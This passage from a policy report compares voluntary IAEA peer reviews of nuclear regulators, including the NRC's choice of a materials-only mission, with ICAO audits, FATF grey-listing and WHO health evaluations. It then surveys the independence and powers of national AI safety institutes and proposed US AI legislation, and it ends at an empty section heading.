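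In July 2022, the NRC's commissioners told the staff to consider a second mission when they approved a report to the other parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety. They also wrote that, if those parties asked about the subject, staff should say that the United States valued the missions and intended to complete an IRRS self-assessment within two years.

In SECY-24-0076, a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission paper from September 2024, Gavrilas compared four kinds of IAEA mission with the option of having none. She proposed delaying the self-assessment until the IAEA had scheduled a visit.

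| Option | What the team would review | Timing the staff proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Full scope | Reactors and radioactive materials under the NRC's jurisdiction | Early 2030s |
| Reactors | Power and research reactors, and the radiation doses they cause | Early 2030s |
| Reduced reactors | Operating power reactors, possibly without the parts of the programme unchanged since 2010 | Early 2030s |
| Materials | Fuel factories, radiation sources, transport, waste, spent fuel storage and decommissioning | Request in 2027, mission in 2029 |
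| None | Nothing | – |

Even the full-scope option left out X-ray machines and radon in mines, which the NRC does not regulate, as well as new types of reactor and fuel. The IAEA had also ruled out a mission devoted to new technologies.

Gavrilas considered every option viable but recommended the materials mission. No IRRS team had reviewed the NRC's materials work, unlike its oversight of operating reactors. The reactor staff were also busy with applications from plant owners to raise their reactors' output and extend their licences, and the NRC did not expect this work to ease before 2030.

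She warned that taking people away from it for a mission could pose "an unacceptable risk to the reputation of the agency". She seems to have meant the NRC's reputation for issuing licences on time, because she also mentioned outside pressure on the agency to become more efficient. Elsewhere she listed reputational risk as an intangible consideration without explaining it, so worry about embarrassing findings may also have played a part.

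### What a mission costs

The NRC withheld its estimates of staff time and money as sensitive internal information. According to the public part of the paper, the host pays the team's travel costs, which the staff expected to be higher than in 2010 because of inflation and perhaps a larger team. These costs are unlikely to deter a rich country, since a team of 22 would cost $220,000 even at an assumed $10,000 per reviewer.

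The host's own work takes far more effort. Gavrilas found that the options differed most in the self-assessment and other preparation, and expected a materials mission to need about as many resources as a reactor mission. The NRC also could not count on its experience to reduce the work, judging by what other repeat hosts had told it.

The NRC also planned to have staff write "issue papers", which the IAEA does not require. These would cover subjects where American rules differ from the IAEA standards, such as periodic safety reviews and how the NRC weighs costs before ordering an upgrade. Each paper would explain why the American rules still protect the public adequately. The papers should save time in interviews and help staff give consistent answers, but that consistency may make it harder for a reviewer to discover disagreements among staff.

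Part of the burden of an IAEA review would fall on the states. Many American states regulate certain radioactive materials themselves under agreements with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), so a review of materials regulation would have to cover their role. The board of the Organization of Agreement States met in April 2024 and told the NRC that participation would place an "undue burden" on state programmes. It promised to support whatever the NRC decided but did not recommend taking part.

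A reactor mission would have required no work from the states, so the staff's choice protected the NRC's busiest engineers partly by burdening other regulators. To reduce that burden, Gavrilas suggested that one state or the board could represent the rest, or that NRC staff could draft the answers and send them to the states for approval.

The states' objection is understandable, but an outside team can be especially useful where regulators share responsibility, as in Romania. If the NRC writes the states' answers, it will save them work but may hide disagreements between the regulators.

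### What the Commission decided

Hanson voted for a full-scope mission in February 2025. He was no longer a commissioner when his colleagues voted that September. The NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2025) lists only Wright, Marzano and Bradley Crowell, who all chose the materials mission.

On 18 November 2025, *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2025) instructed the staff to wait three years before asking the IAEA for the mission. The request is therefore due in November 2028. Gavrilas had allowed about two years between request and visit, which would bring the team to the United States around the end of 2030. The staff must also keep considering when a reactor mission might be appropriate, but that mission has no date.

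Wright wrote that it was "not the right time" to include reactors. He wanted the delay so that the NRC could finish changing its procedures. The ADVANCE Act, a 2024 law meant to speed up the licensing of new reactors, and a 2025 executive order from President Trump required extensive reforms. Crowell had previously supported a full-scope mission and still saw much to gain from one, but in *SECY-24-0076* (2025) he worried that the NRC lacked the budget and staff for it.

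Crowell's reason to postpone the IRRS team's visit was a possible shortage of staff, which is among the problems these teams find most easily. This is awkward for a voluntary system, because understaffed regulators may have the least time to prepare for a review even though they may benefit most from it.

Wright's argument for a delay is stronger, at least if the delay is short. Reviewers who arrived in the middle of the reforms would spend much of their time on rules that were about to change, but they might notice a mistake while it was still easy to correct. Marzano thought a later reactor review would be important because it could assess how the NRC had handled advanced reactors under the new rules, but without a date, nobody can be sure that review will happen.

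The reforms have led some people to question whether the NRC is still independent in its licensing and oversight. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC commissioners talk reforms, roles at Day 1 of RIC 2026* (2026) reported that Ho Nieh, by then the NRC's chairman, defended the agency. The materials mission could examine this dispute, because every IRRS mission covers the government's responsibilities and the regulator's independence, but it will take place several years after the reforms.

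### Where review is a duty

The EU has removed much of this discretion. Its 2009 nuclear safety directive already required reviews of regulators. Article 8e of the 2014 amendment now requires each member state, at least once every ten years, to assess its own legal framework and regulator and to invite an international peer review of relevant parts of them. The rule also applies to countries without reactors, such as Ireland.

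The IRRS is voluntary, but IAEA officials told NucNet that it had become member states' "preferred choice". EU money probably helped. According to the IAEA, the EU co-funded projects from 2011 to 2023 that supported the missions, paid for training reviewers and helped shorten the self-assessment questionnaires. Regulators outside the EU also benefit from the shorter questionnaires.

A government under this duty can still choose the year within each decade, has some influence over the scope, and can reject the team's advice. But it cannot use its regulator's workload as a reason to postpone the review indefinitely.

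The same directive also created topical peer reviews, in which European experts examine one technical subject across many countries at least every six years. The first, on ageing reactors, involved 19 countries and drew more than 2,300 questions from reviewers, other experts and civil society groups, according to the European Nuclear Safety Regulators Group's *Topical Peer Reviews*. A topical review gives a better view of a particular hazard than an IRRS mission does, but it does not examine whether a regulator has enough staff or independence.

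### Pressure from other governments

Elsewhere, governments encourage one another to host reviews but do not require it. In September 2011, after the Fukushima accident, IAEA member states adopted an action plan that asked every country with nuclear power plants to "voluntarily" host regular IRRS missions, each with a follow-up within three years. Hosts such as Britain and Pakistan have not kept strictly to that timetable.

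The Convention on Nuclear Safety gives governments a regular occasion to put pressure on one another. In April 2026 it had 98 parties, 37 of which had nuclear power plants in operation, under construction or permanently shut down. About every three years, the parties write national reports, send one another questions and meet in Vienna to discuss the answers in groups. In their reports, they should also describe what they have done about findings from international peer reviews, so a government that has neglected an IRRS recommendation may have to explain why to the others.

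The groups can also comment when a country fails to host a mission. In 2023, according to the NRC, one group set the United States a "challenge" to decide on the scope and timing of another mission.

The NRC had started deliberating the previous year, so the challenge did not cause the deliberations. The NRC may have started them because it expected such questions, since the commissioners gave their instructions in a decision about the Convention report and prepared an answer for other governments. The group had asked only for a decision, and the pressure produced one. Under that decision, a team will review the materials programme that the 2010 mission left out, but the reactors, which are the subject of the Convention, will have to wait.

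The process works best when governments take it seriously. The Convention on Nuclear Safety's *Summary Report* (2026) reports that 11 parties missed that year's meeting, 13 had submitted no national report and 33 had asked no written questions. None of the 11 absentees or the 13 without a report has a nuclear power plant, which makes these lapses less worrying. Iran, which has a power reactor, has not joined the Convention. The countries that took part exchanged 5,481 written questions and answered all but 79, and the groups identified 164 challenges.

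### Who is missing, and what that does to the evidence

The IAEA's *Peer Review and Advisory Services Calendar* lists missions that have taken place or are due. The agency does not seem to publish a list of countries that have reactors but have never hosted an IRRS mission, so nobody can easily check which governments have avoided one.

Some countries go many years between missions. China hosted full missions in 2010 and 2025, with a follow-up in 2016. The United States has 94 power reactors in operation, and no IRRS team has examined their regulation since 2014. Both countries have sent regulators to review other countries in the meantime. The United States is more open to some kinds of foreign inspection. The Wolf Creek power station in Kansas hosted an IAEA review of its own operations in 2020 and a follow-up in 2024. The plant's managers answer for the results of that kind of review,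 and the NRC has much less to prepare than for an IRRS mission.

Because some regulators have not been reviewed, the published reports may not be representative of regulators in general. A government that expects a poor result can choose not to invite a mission, which would make regulators look better in the reports than they are overall. But some regulators welcome a team because they want help with problems, and their reports will contain more findings. Without information about the regulators that were not reviewed, it is impossible to tell which effect is larger.

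The IAEA has named the ten areas in which review teams made the most recommendations and suggestions between 2018 and 2022, though it doesn't give a figure for each. Regulations on radiation safety come first, and the list also includes the regulator's staffing and competence. Some host countries, such as Cameroon, have no power reactors and mainly regulate medical and industrial sources, so the list may describe the problems of small radiation regulators better than those of an authority overseeing dozens of reactors.

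The follow-up figures probably overstate how often countries act on a review's findings. In the same period, the IAEA found that teams had closed just under 85 per cent of the findings they went back to check, with rates for individual countries between 50 and 98 per cent. But those countries had all invited a team to return, and a government that had done nothing would be less likely to invite one. The figures leave out cases such as the advice that Japan neglected before Fukushima.

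## What do compulsory or scored reviews in other fields achieve?

The IRRS is voluntary, and the IAEA gives no score that outsiders could use to compare participating countries. By contrast, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits every member state's aviation regulator and expresses the result as a percentage. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering, publishes a list of countries with serious weaknesses, and foreign banks react to it. The World Health Organization (WHO) runs a review that is also voluntary but has scores, and the COVID-19 pandemic allowed researchers to test those scores.

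### How aviation audits became compulsory

ICAO, a United Nations agency, writes the international standards for civil aviation, but each state licenses and supervises its own pilots and airlines. In 1995 some states complained that ICAO could not ensure that others did this properly. ICAO responded with a voluntary programme, funded by donations, that covered pilot licensing, airline operations and the airworthiness of aircraft. Only the assessed state saw the results. According to its *Evolution from voluntary assessment to mandatory audits*, ICAO carried out 67 assessments in two years and confirmed a worldwide problem.

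Graham Warwick, an aviation journalist, reported that 85 states had asked for an assessment under the voluntary programme and 70 had received one. Assad Kotaite, then president of ICAO's Council, called the programme "very successful". But its findings suggested that the states that had not volunteered probably had similar problems. In 1997 the heads of national aviation authorities recommended compulsory audits, paid for from ICAO's regular budget, so that every state would face the same criteria and methods. The rising number of accidents and growing air traffic added to the pressure for this change.

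ICAO's member states approved compulsory audits in October 1998, and the audits began on 1 January 1999. FlightGlobal reported that the members agreed to use the audits only for safety, because they feared commercial exploitation. Each state also had to sign a standard agreement with ICAO that it could not amend.

Flight International reported that some states occasionally refused, on grounds of sovereignty, to recognise ICAO's right to audit them. Even so, ICAO had audited 187 of its 193 members by the end of 2024, according to its *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*. The exceptions were Dominica, Kiribati, Somalia, South Sudan, Tuvalu and Yemen. States can ask to postpone an audit, and ten did so successfully between 2022 and 2024. ICAO now shows its members which states have postponed and why, whereas the IAEA discloses less about countries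 that never invite an IRRS team.

### How ICAO calculates a score

ICAO divides a state's safety oversight into eight "critical elements". The table shows the average percentage score for each element across the 159 states ICAO had reviewed under its current method.

| Critical element | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation law | 73.9 | 78.3 |
| Detailed regulations | 65.8 | 74.9 |
| Authorities with defined functions, staff and money | 60.8 | 72.6 |
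| Qualifications and training of technical staff | 48.5 | 63.2 |
| Guidance, tools and safety information | 63.8 | 71.7 |
| Licensing and certification | 69.4 | 74.0 |
| Surveillance, including inspections | 58.6 | 63.1 |
| Resolution of safety problems | 55.1 | 57.1 |

For the audits of 2022 to 2024, ICAO had a list of 790 questions, each belonging to one element. Auditors mark each answer satisfactory or not satisfactory and leave out questions that do not apply, such as those on aircraft design in a country that designs no aircraft. The score, which ICAO calls "effective implementation", is:

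Effective implementation (%) = satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions × 100

A state with 600 applicable questions and 420 satisfactory answers would score 70 per cent. Every question has the same weight, so a missing form can lower the score as much as a missing inspection programme. ICAO partly corrects for this with a separate percentage for "priority" questions, which affect flight safety most.

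In an ICAO audit, the state has to prove that it complies. If auditors cannot get enough evidence, they record a deficiency. To clear it, the state must fix everything the finding describes, and ICAO must verify the evidence. IRRS follow-up teams, by contrast, sometimes close findings before the work is finished.

Since 2007 ICAO has also labelled the worst problems "significant safety concerns". A state with such a problem must fix it immediately, and if it does not, ICAO tells all the other members. In 2010 the members asked ICAO's Council to find a way to tell the public as well.

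ICAO disclosed its audit results in stages. From 1999 all member states could see a summary of each audit, and later the full report. In March 2006 the aviation heads of 153 states agreed to post results on ICAO's public website, according to an article published by the Flight Safety Foundation (2006). Its author had proposed the meeting after six major fatal accidents in August and September 2005, which he called a "dramatic reminder" that weaknesses ICAO had been finding since 1999 were still there.

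### What the audits have changed

ICAO asks every state the same questions, so it can measure how common a weakness is. Nobody outside the IAEA can do this for nuclear regulators. In 45 per cent of states, the government does not ensure that aviation authorities can attract and keep enough qualified technical staff, and in 35 per cent it has no effective way of ensuring that they have enough money. ICAO describes the staff shortage as the main obstacle to effective oversight. After 25 years of compulsory audits, aviation regulators have much the same problem that IRRS teams report in nuclear regulators.

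The average score rose from 62.5 per cent in 2014 to 68.7 per cent in 2024. Most of the improvement was in setting up arrangements such as laws, regulations and training, which is evidently easier than getting airlines to fix known faults. The first five elements in the table, which cover these arrangements, rose by an average of 9.6 percentage points. The last three, which cover how regulators use them, rose by an average of only 3.7.

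ICAO's auditors have also found that national authorities often base their guidance for air traffic services inspectors closely on ICAO's audit questions. This guidance may satisfy an auditor, but inspectors often cannot tell from it what to check or how.

ICAO concludes from repeated audits that states tend to improve each time, but the tendency is weak. In the ten years to 2024, 50 results were better than the previous one, by an average of 21 points, and 39 (44 per cent) were worse, by an average of 15. Some of the declines may come from stricter auditors or new questions rather than poorer regulation.

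The evidence on accidents is weaker still. ICAO compares the number of fatal accidents with a projection that applies the lowest accident rate from 1975 to 1999 to growing traffic. Actual accidents fell well below the projection. But the projection assumes no progress of any kind, and ICAO acknowledges that aircraft and navigation technology also improved after 1999, so it is impossible to tell from this comparison how much of the difference is due to the audits.

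### The money laundering list

FATF began as a project of the G7 countries. Its "mutual evaluations" resemble IRRS missions in some ways. About five experts from other countries, including at least one specialist each in law, finance and policing, study a country's documents and then visit for about ten working days. The main difference is that FATF's members then discuss the report in a plenary meeting, at least 27 weeks after the visit. The country can argue its case, but the plenary has the final say over the report's content and wording.

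FATF gives separate ratings for whether a country has the laws and institutions that the standards require ("technical compliance") and whether they work ("effectiveness"). A country that obliges its banks to report suspicious payments but has no police officers who read the reports could do well on the first rating and badly on the second. The IRRS team that visited Japan in 2007 had no such division to work with, and it accepted legal duties as evidence that the regulator was independent in practice. FATF is putting more emphasis on effectiveness in its current round of evaluations, which began in late 2025.

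FATF publishes two lists three times a year. Countries on the "grey list" have serious deficiencies but have agreed to work on them under increased monitoring. The "black list" is for countries that have not done enough and are not cooperating.

*Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) explains that the grey list works through banks. The list itself does not formally restrict any transaction. A bank in a small country usually needs a larger foreign bank to handle its international payments. Many large banks have automated systems that classify countries by risk, and they update these systems when FATF publishes its list. They may then check payments from a listed country more closely or stop serving its banks.

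Lagarda and Verastegui measured the effect of grey-listing on flows of money, using data on 86 countries, 45 of which had been on the list. They compared flows in the months around a listing with those expected from economic conditions, and found that inflows fell by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP. They also looked for a sudden change at the time of publication and found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. Countries that left the list recovered only 40 to 70 per cent of the loss. The effect on outflows was smaller and less certain.

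Earlier research was less consistent. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, also found a large fall in inflows. But Kudrle's 2009 study of 38 tax havens found little sign of any effect, and a 2017 study of 126 countries by Balakina and colleagues found no consistent effect. Lagarda and Verastegui blame the annual or other infrequent data in much of the older work, which can hide a sudden change. This is plausible, but the size of the effect remains uncertain because FATF lists countries for weak controls, which may deter investors anyway, and banks may react before the official announcement.

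The grey list puts far more pressure on a government than an IRRS report does, but the pressure varies by country. The losses were concentrated in emerging and developing economies and in countries more open to trade and foreign capital, so a richer country with equally poor controls might lose much less.

It is also unclear whether the pressure reduces crime. Lagarda and Verastegui say they measured how financial markets reacted, not money laundering. They cite a 2025 study by Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues, who argue that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of "superficial compliance" while harming their economies. A finance minister who needs to get a country off the list quickly has good reason to start with the changes that evaluators can verify most easily.

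### Health scores and the pandemic

WHO introduced the Joint External Evaluation (JEE) in February 2016, after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. Until then it had relied on countries to report on themselves. A JEE examines whether a country can prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, so it is broader than a review of a single regulator. Ministries and agencies first consult one another and assess their own arrangements. Foreign experts from a WHO list then score the country from 1 (lowest) to 5 (highest) in 19 areas, such as laboratories and disease surveillance. WHO publishes the report and recommends a new evaluation every four to five years.

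Countries can decline a Joint External Evaluation (JEE), but scores and publication did not deter most of them. According to *Governing and Measuring Health Security*, more than 100 countries had completed one by 2021, most of them low- or middle-income.

The pandemic was an unusually good test of these scores because almost every country faced the same new virus within a few months. An early study, *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues, 2020), compared the scores with reported COVID-19 deaths up to 1 July 2020. Countries with higher scores tended to have slightly more deaths per million people (a correlation of 0.37). After adjustment for other factors, such as the share of people aged 65 or over, the scores no longer predicted deaths.

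Jain, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Joint External Evaluation scores and communicable disease deaths*, studied 91 countries and adjusted for factors including age, access to health care and government restrictions. Higher scores were associated with more reported COVID-19 deaths three months into the pandemic, but the link was not significant after six or twelve months. Higher scores were also associated with fewer deaths from ordinary infectious diseases in 2019. *Evaluation of joint external evaluation to COVID-19 and other infectious diseases*, which covered 96 countries, reports a similar contrast.

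Jain and colleagues suggest that the JEE is better suited to outbreaks of known diseases. It records whether a country has laboratories and procedures, but not whether it can expand testing a hundredfold within weeks. They also point out that political leaders, rather than health agencies, made many of the main decisions during the pandemic.

Reported deaths are a poor measure, though, because a country with good laboratories will find more of its cases. In *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022) therefore used estimates of all infections and deaths in 177 countries up to September 2021, including those governments had missed. They adjusted for age, income, altitude and other factors. None of the 12 preparedness measures they tested, including parts of the JEE, had a meaningful link with infection rates or with the share of infected people who died. Infection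 rates were lower where people trusted the government and one another, and where there was less corruption.

Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024), in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, reached a more favourable result with estimates from the same institute. They studied only the period before widespread vaccination and adjusted for national income, missed deaths and age. A 10 per cent higher JEE score was associated with a 19 per cent lower death rate in the first 100 days after a country's first case, and a 15 per cent lower rate in the first 300. The scores had no clear link with reported deaths, so the result depends on the correction to the death figures.

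That correction depends on a model that, where few deaths were registered, estimates them partly from other characteristics of the country, some of which may be related to preparedness. Wealth is another complication. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined a different preparedness score, the Global Health Security Index, in 59 countries. Higher scores went with fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, but the link was weaker among rich countries alone and among emerging economies alone.

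A good JEE score may have helped a little early in the pandemic, but it was a poor guide to which countries would do well. Although WHO designed the scores to help countries track their own progress, not to rank them, Haider and colleagues note that politicians compared their countries with neighbours and rivals. The IAEA would probably have the same trouble if it started to score nuclear regulators, even if its reports warned against such comparisons.

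### The four reviews side by side

| | IRRS | ICAO audit | FATF evaluation | JEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must take part | Nobody, except EU members | All member states | Members of FATF and its regional bodies | Nobody |
| Yardstick | IAEA safety standards | ICAO standards, through a fixed list of questions | FATF standards | Capacities needed under the International Health Regulations |
| Score | None | Percentage | Separate ratings for compliance and effectiveness | 1 to 5 in each area |
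| Publication | Host decides | Summary public, full report open to member states | Public lists three times a year | Public report |
| Consequence of a bad result | Advice and a possible follow-up | Low public score; flag for the worst problems | Possible listing, with loss of foreign money | Priorities for a national plan |
| Evidence of effect | Hosts close most findings; effect on safety unknown | Scores up 6 points in ten years; effect on accidents unclear | Listing reduces inflows; effect on crime unclear | Mixed link with COVID-19 deaths |

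There is no good evidence that any of the four reviews reduces the harm it is meant to prevent. They may still work, but an effect would be hard to detect because air crashes and pandemics have many causes and there is rarely a comparable group of unreviewed countries. Without that evidence, nobody can use lives saved to justify making reviews compulsory or scoring them.

### Do compulsion and scores make hosts less candid?

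The main argument against making the IRRS more like an ICAO audit or a FATF evaluation is that hosts might disclose less. Review teams learn a lot from what hosts choose to tell them. The managers of Romania's nuclear regulator might have told their IRRS team about fewer problems if each one had lowered a published score or led foreign banks to withdraw.

The best numbers on candour come from health. Besides the voluntary Joint External Evaluation (JEE), WHO has a compulsory self-assessment that countries complete every year. *Estimating global public health security preparedness capacity* (Bishowkarma, Bell and colleagues, 2026), written entirely by WHO staff, compares the two in 108 cases where a country did both in the same year. On a scale of 0 to 100, countries rated themselves on average 13 points higher than the JEE did. In 2016 and 2017 the gap was 20 points, which is one full level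 on the five-level scale.

The gap could arise because compulsion makes countries hide their problems, or because outsiders take part in only one of the two exercises. People may overrate their own work even when nobody forces them to report it. The gap also shrank to 6 points in 2022 and 2023, although the self-assessment was still compulsory. Bishowkarma and colleagues think that a more gradual scoring scheme helped. Part of the change may have other causes, since different countries took part in each period and the earliest questionnaire did not use the five levels. Still, if clearer questions can remove much of the exaggeration, compulsion is probably not its main cause.

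ICAO also depends less on candour than the IAEA does, because it issues a finding against a state that withholds evidence. This works well for anything that should leave a written record, such as a training plan or an inspection report, but badly for judging whether a regulator gives in when an airline complains about the cost of a repair. No document will prove that it never does, and a compulsory audit is unlikely to make a manager volunteer an example. An outside team needs candour most when it examines independence, which is also where IRRS reports have the weakest evidence.

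A review can use compulsion, scores or penalties separately, although much of the argument treats them as a single package. The EU requires its members to host a peer review of their nuclear regulators but attaches no score or penalty. The JEE has public scores but is voluntary.

Of these features, a duty to host has the strongest case. It brings in governments that would otherwise stay away, and the available evidence does not show that it makes hosts less open. The main drawback is the staff and money it requires. ICAO listed only 114 auditors at the end of 2024, some on loan from member states, and it says demand exceeds what its staff can handle. A compulsory review also needs a permanent budget, and the IRRS already has trouble finding enough reviewers.

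The case for scores is weaker. Scores can show whether regulators are improving and which weaknesses are common, but they also encourage regulators to focus on whatever the questions cover. ICAO also publishes the share of states with a particular weakness without naming them. The IAEA could do the same without creating a ranking that anyone would try to protect.

Penalties are the most likely to damage candour, but much depends on what a bad result leads to. A country that admits a weakness to FATF may lose foreign investment, whereas admitting one in a JEE may attract funding, because governments and donors also use the results to decide where to spend money. A health ministry short of laboratories therefore has a reason to be frank, and perhaps even to exaggerate. The same could be true of a nuclear regulator that wants a bigger budget, as long as its government responds to the finding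 by paying for more inspectors rather than by replacing the people who reported the shortage.

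## Which national AI bodies could be reviewed?

Most national AI safety institutes are not regulators. They test advanced AI models with the developers' permission and cannot stop a company from releasing a model they consider dangerous. The main exception is the European Union's AI Office, which enforces a law. A peer review could examine any of these bodies, but some of the questions reviewers usually ask about nuclear regulators would not apply to most of them.

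### The candidates in late 2026

The British government set up its AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023 under the name AI Safety Institute. AISI describes itself as the world's largest government team dedicated to AI safety and security research. Its American counterpart, a unit of the Commerce Department, was known until recently as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name probably follows from a September 2026 executive order directing federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

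| Body | Where it sits | Legal basis | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK: AI Security Institute | Central government; ministry broken up in July 2026 | Government decision | None |
| US: CAISSI | Department of Commerce | Government decision | None from Congress |
| EU: AI Office | European Commission | AI Act (2024) | Can demand information and access; the Commission can order a model's withdrawal and impose fines |
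| Japan: AI Safety Institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency, under the economy ministry, METI | Government decision | None |
| South Korea: AI Safety Institute | A state-funded research institute under the Ministry of Science and ICT | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | None of its own; the ministry can investigate and fine |
| Singapore: AI Safety Institute | A research centre at Nanyang Technological University | Government designation | None |
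| Canada: AI Safety Institute | Ministry of innovation and industry | Government decision | None |
| India: AI Safety Institute | A network of institutions under the electronics and IT ministry | Government programme | None |
| China: AI Safety and Development Association | A group of existing research organisations | None of its own | None of its own; the internet regulator can keep a service off the market |

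AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists Australia, France and Kenya among the members of the institutes' international network, but not India or China.

Funding and staffing are hard to compare because governments publish different figures. The British institute put its funding at £66 million a year in 2025. Canada announced C$50 million over five years when it launched its institute in November 2024, and Congress allowed the American one up to $10 million in its first budget. The European Commission has said that its AI Office has more than 125 staff, but some of them promote AI rather than supervise it.

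Even the British institute's parent ministry is not entirely clear. Andy Burnham became prime minister on 20 July 2026 and dissolved the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) the next day. *英国首相伯纳姆解散科技部 DSIT职能一分为三引发争议* (2026), published by the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that AI strategy went to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. The Cabinet Office is probably the institute's new parent, since it now publishes much of the government's news about the institute. But in late October the institute's website still described the institute as part of DSIT.

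### Evaluators and regulators

A nuclear regulator can refuse a licence, so operators have to answer its questions. An AI evaluation body, by contrast, usually needs a company's cooperation to get early access to a model, test it with its safeguards switched off, or see how the company trained it.

In Britain this cooperation rests on agreements. AISI has a research partnership with Google DeepMind, and it works with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere under those companies' broader memoranda of understanding with the government. The government's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, tasked the institute with informing policy and supplying technical tools for regulation. The institute has not asked for a larger role. In October 2026 it published its view of which safety practices developers most urgently need, and AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*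 (2026) states that it is "not seeking to mandate requirements".

The same day, the British minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, asked companies not to release a system if they cannot adequately control its risks, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). A minister with a licensing authority could require this. If AISI found that a new model gave dangerous help with a cyberattack, it could tell the company and the minister. The company would probably listen, since a public row would be bad for business, but it would still decide whether to release the model.

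The EU's AI Office is both an evaluator and a regulator. Under the AI Act, companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission, acting through the AI Office, has been able to demand documents, test a model itself, require the company to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A nuclear regulator can stop a plant from starting up, but the AI Act does not require companies to get a licence before they release these models.

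South Korea and China each divide the work between separate bodies. The Korean institute does research and testing, while the science ministry enforces the law, with fines of at most 30 million won (roughly $20,000). China's association has no authority, and power lies with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, which requires many public chatbots to pass a security assessment and register before launch. This requirement is closer to a licence than anything in the EU or Britain, though the assessment focuses heavily on politically forbidden content.

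### The American bills

Congress might turn the American evaluator into a regulator or create a separate one. In July 2026 two Republican House members, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, proposed the FRONTIER Act with Democratic support. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would have required independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that varied by developer size. It also aimed to replace differing state laws with uniform national standards.

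By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the US House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published principles that included a role for federal testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

By early December there were three major proposals, which the newsletter Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

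- The revised FRONTIER Act, now led by the Democrat Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require the government's approval before a company releases an advanced model, which makes it the closest of the three to nuclear licensing.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, much as the NRC keeps resident inspectors at nuclear plants. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

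None of these bills is law. Any that has not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse.

A peer review could be useful while lawmakers are still designing the regulator, because advice about legal powers is easier to follow before a law passes. Belarus invited an IRRS team before its first nuclear plant was running. Reviewers would probably start with which department would house the regulator. The Commerce Department exists largely to help American business, so a regulator inside it would raise the same question about independence that the 2007 team in Japan failed to press about NISA and its parent ministry, METI.

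### How independent are they?

Most of the AI bodies would not meet the IAEA's requirement that a regulator be separate from those who promote the technology. Japan's institute belongs to an agency under METI, the ministry that housed the country's nuclear regulator, NISA, before the Fukushima accident. The Canadian, Korean and Indian institutes are under ministries whose duties include developing a national AI industry. The EU's AI Office has one unit for AI safety and another for AI innovation, so the two functions would have to be separated within a single office.

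This matters less for an evaluator than for a regulator, because an evaluator makes no regulatory decisions that a minister could pressure it to change. But it still chooses which models to test, what to publish and how bluntly to word it, and a ministry seeking a company's investment has reasons to care about all of these choices.

The US administration was planning in October to transfer three senior officials from CAISSI, the country's AI testing agency, to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios and national cyber director Sean Cairncross had been helping to manage the centre for about six months. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The move may well help test results reach decision-makers. It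 also means that the evaluators report to officials of an administration that wants American companies to stay ahead, which would make it awkward to find that one of those companies should delay its best model.

Britain has a milder version of the same problem. Jade Leung was the AI Security Institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser at the same time, according to the press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Since September 2026 she has been the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Such joint roles give the institute's evidence a short route to the prime minister. But the government also wants AI to bring economic growth, and an outside reviewer would want to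 know what happens when the institute's findings conflict with the adviser's job.

An institute's dependence on AI companies may be the harder problem. If it publishes a harsh assessment, it risks getting the company's next model later or with less information about it, and its staff can foresee this even if no company makes a threat.

The institutes and the companies also hire from the same small pool of specialists. Leung and the British institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, both previously worked at OpenAI. The American institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, joined Anthropic after leaving in 2025. None of this suggests misconduct, and an institute that refused to hire from the companies would know much less about how they build models. Nuclear regulators have the same difficulty, and some deal with it through rules such as Romania's one-year wait for managers who come from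 licence holders. Reviewers could check whether the AI institutes have such rules and whether the rules also cover staff who leave to join the companies.

### When the evaluator causes the incident

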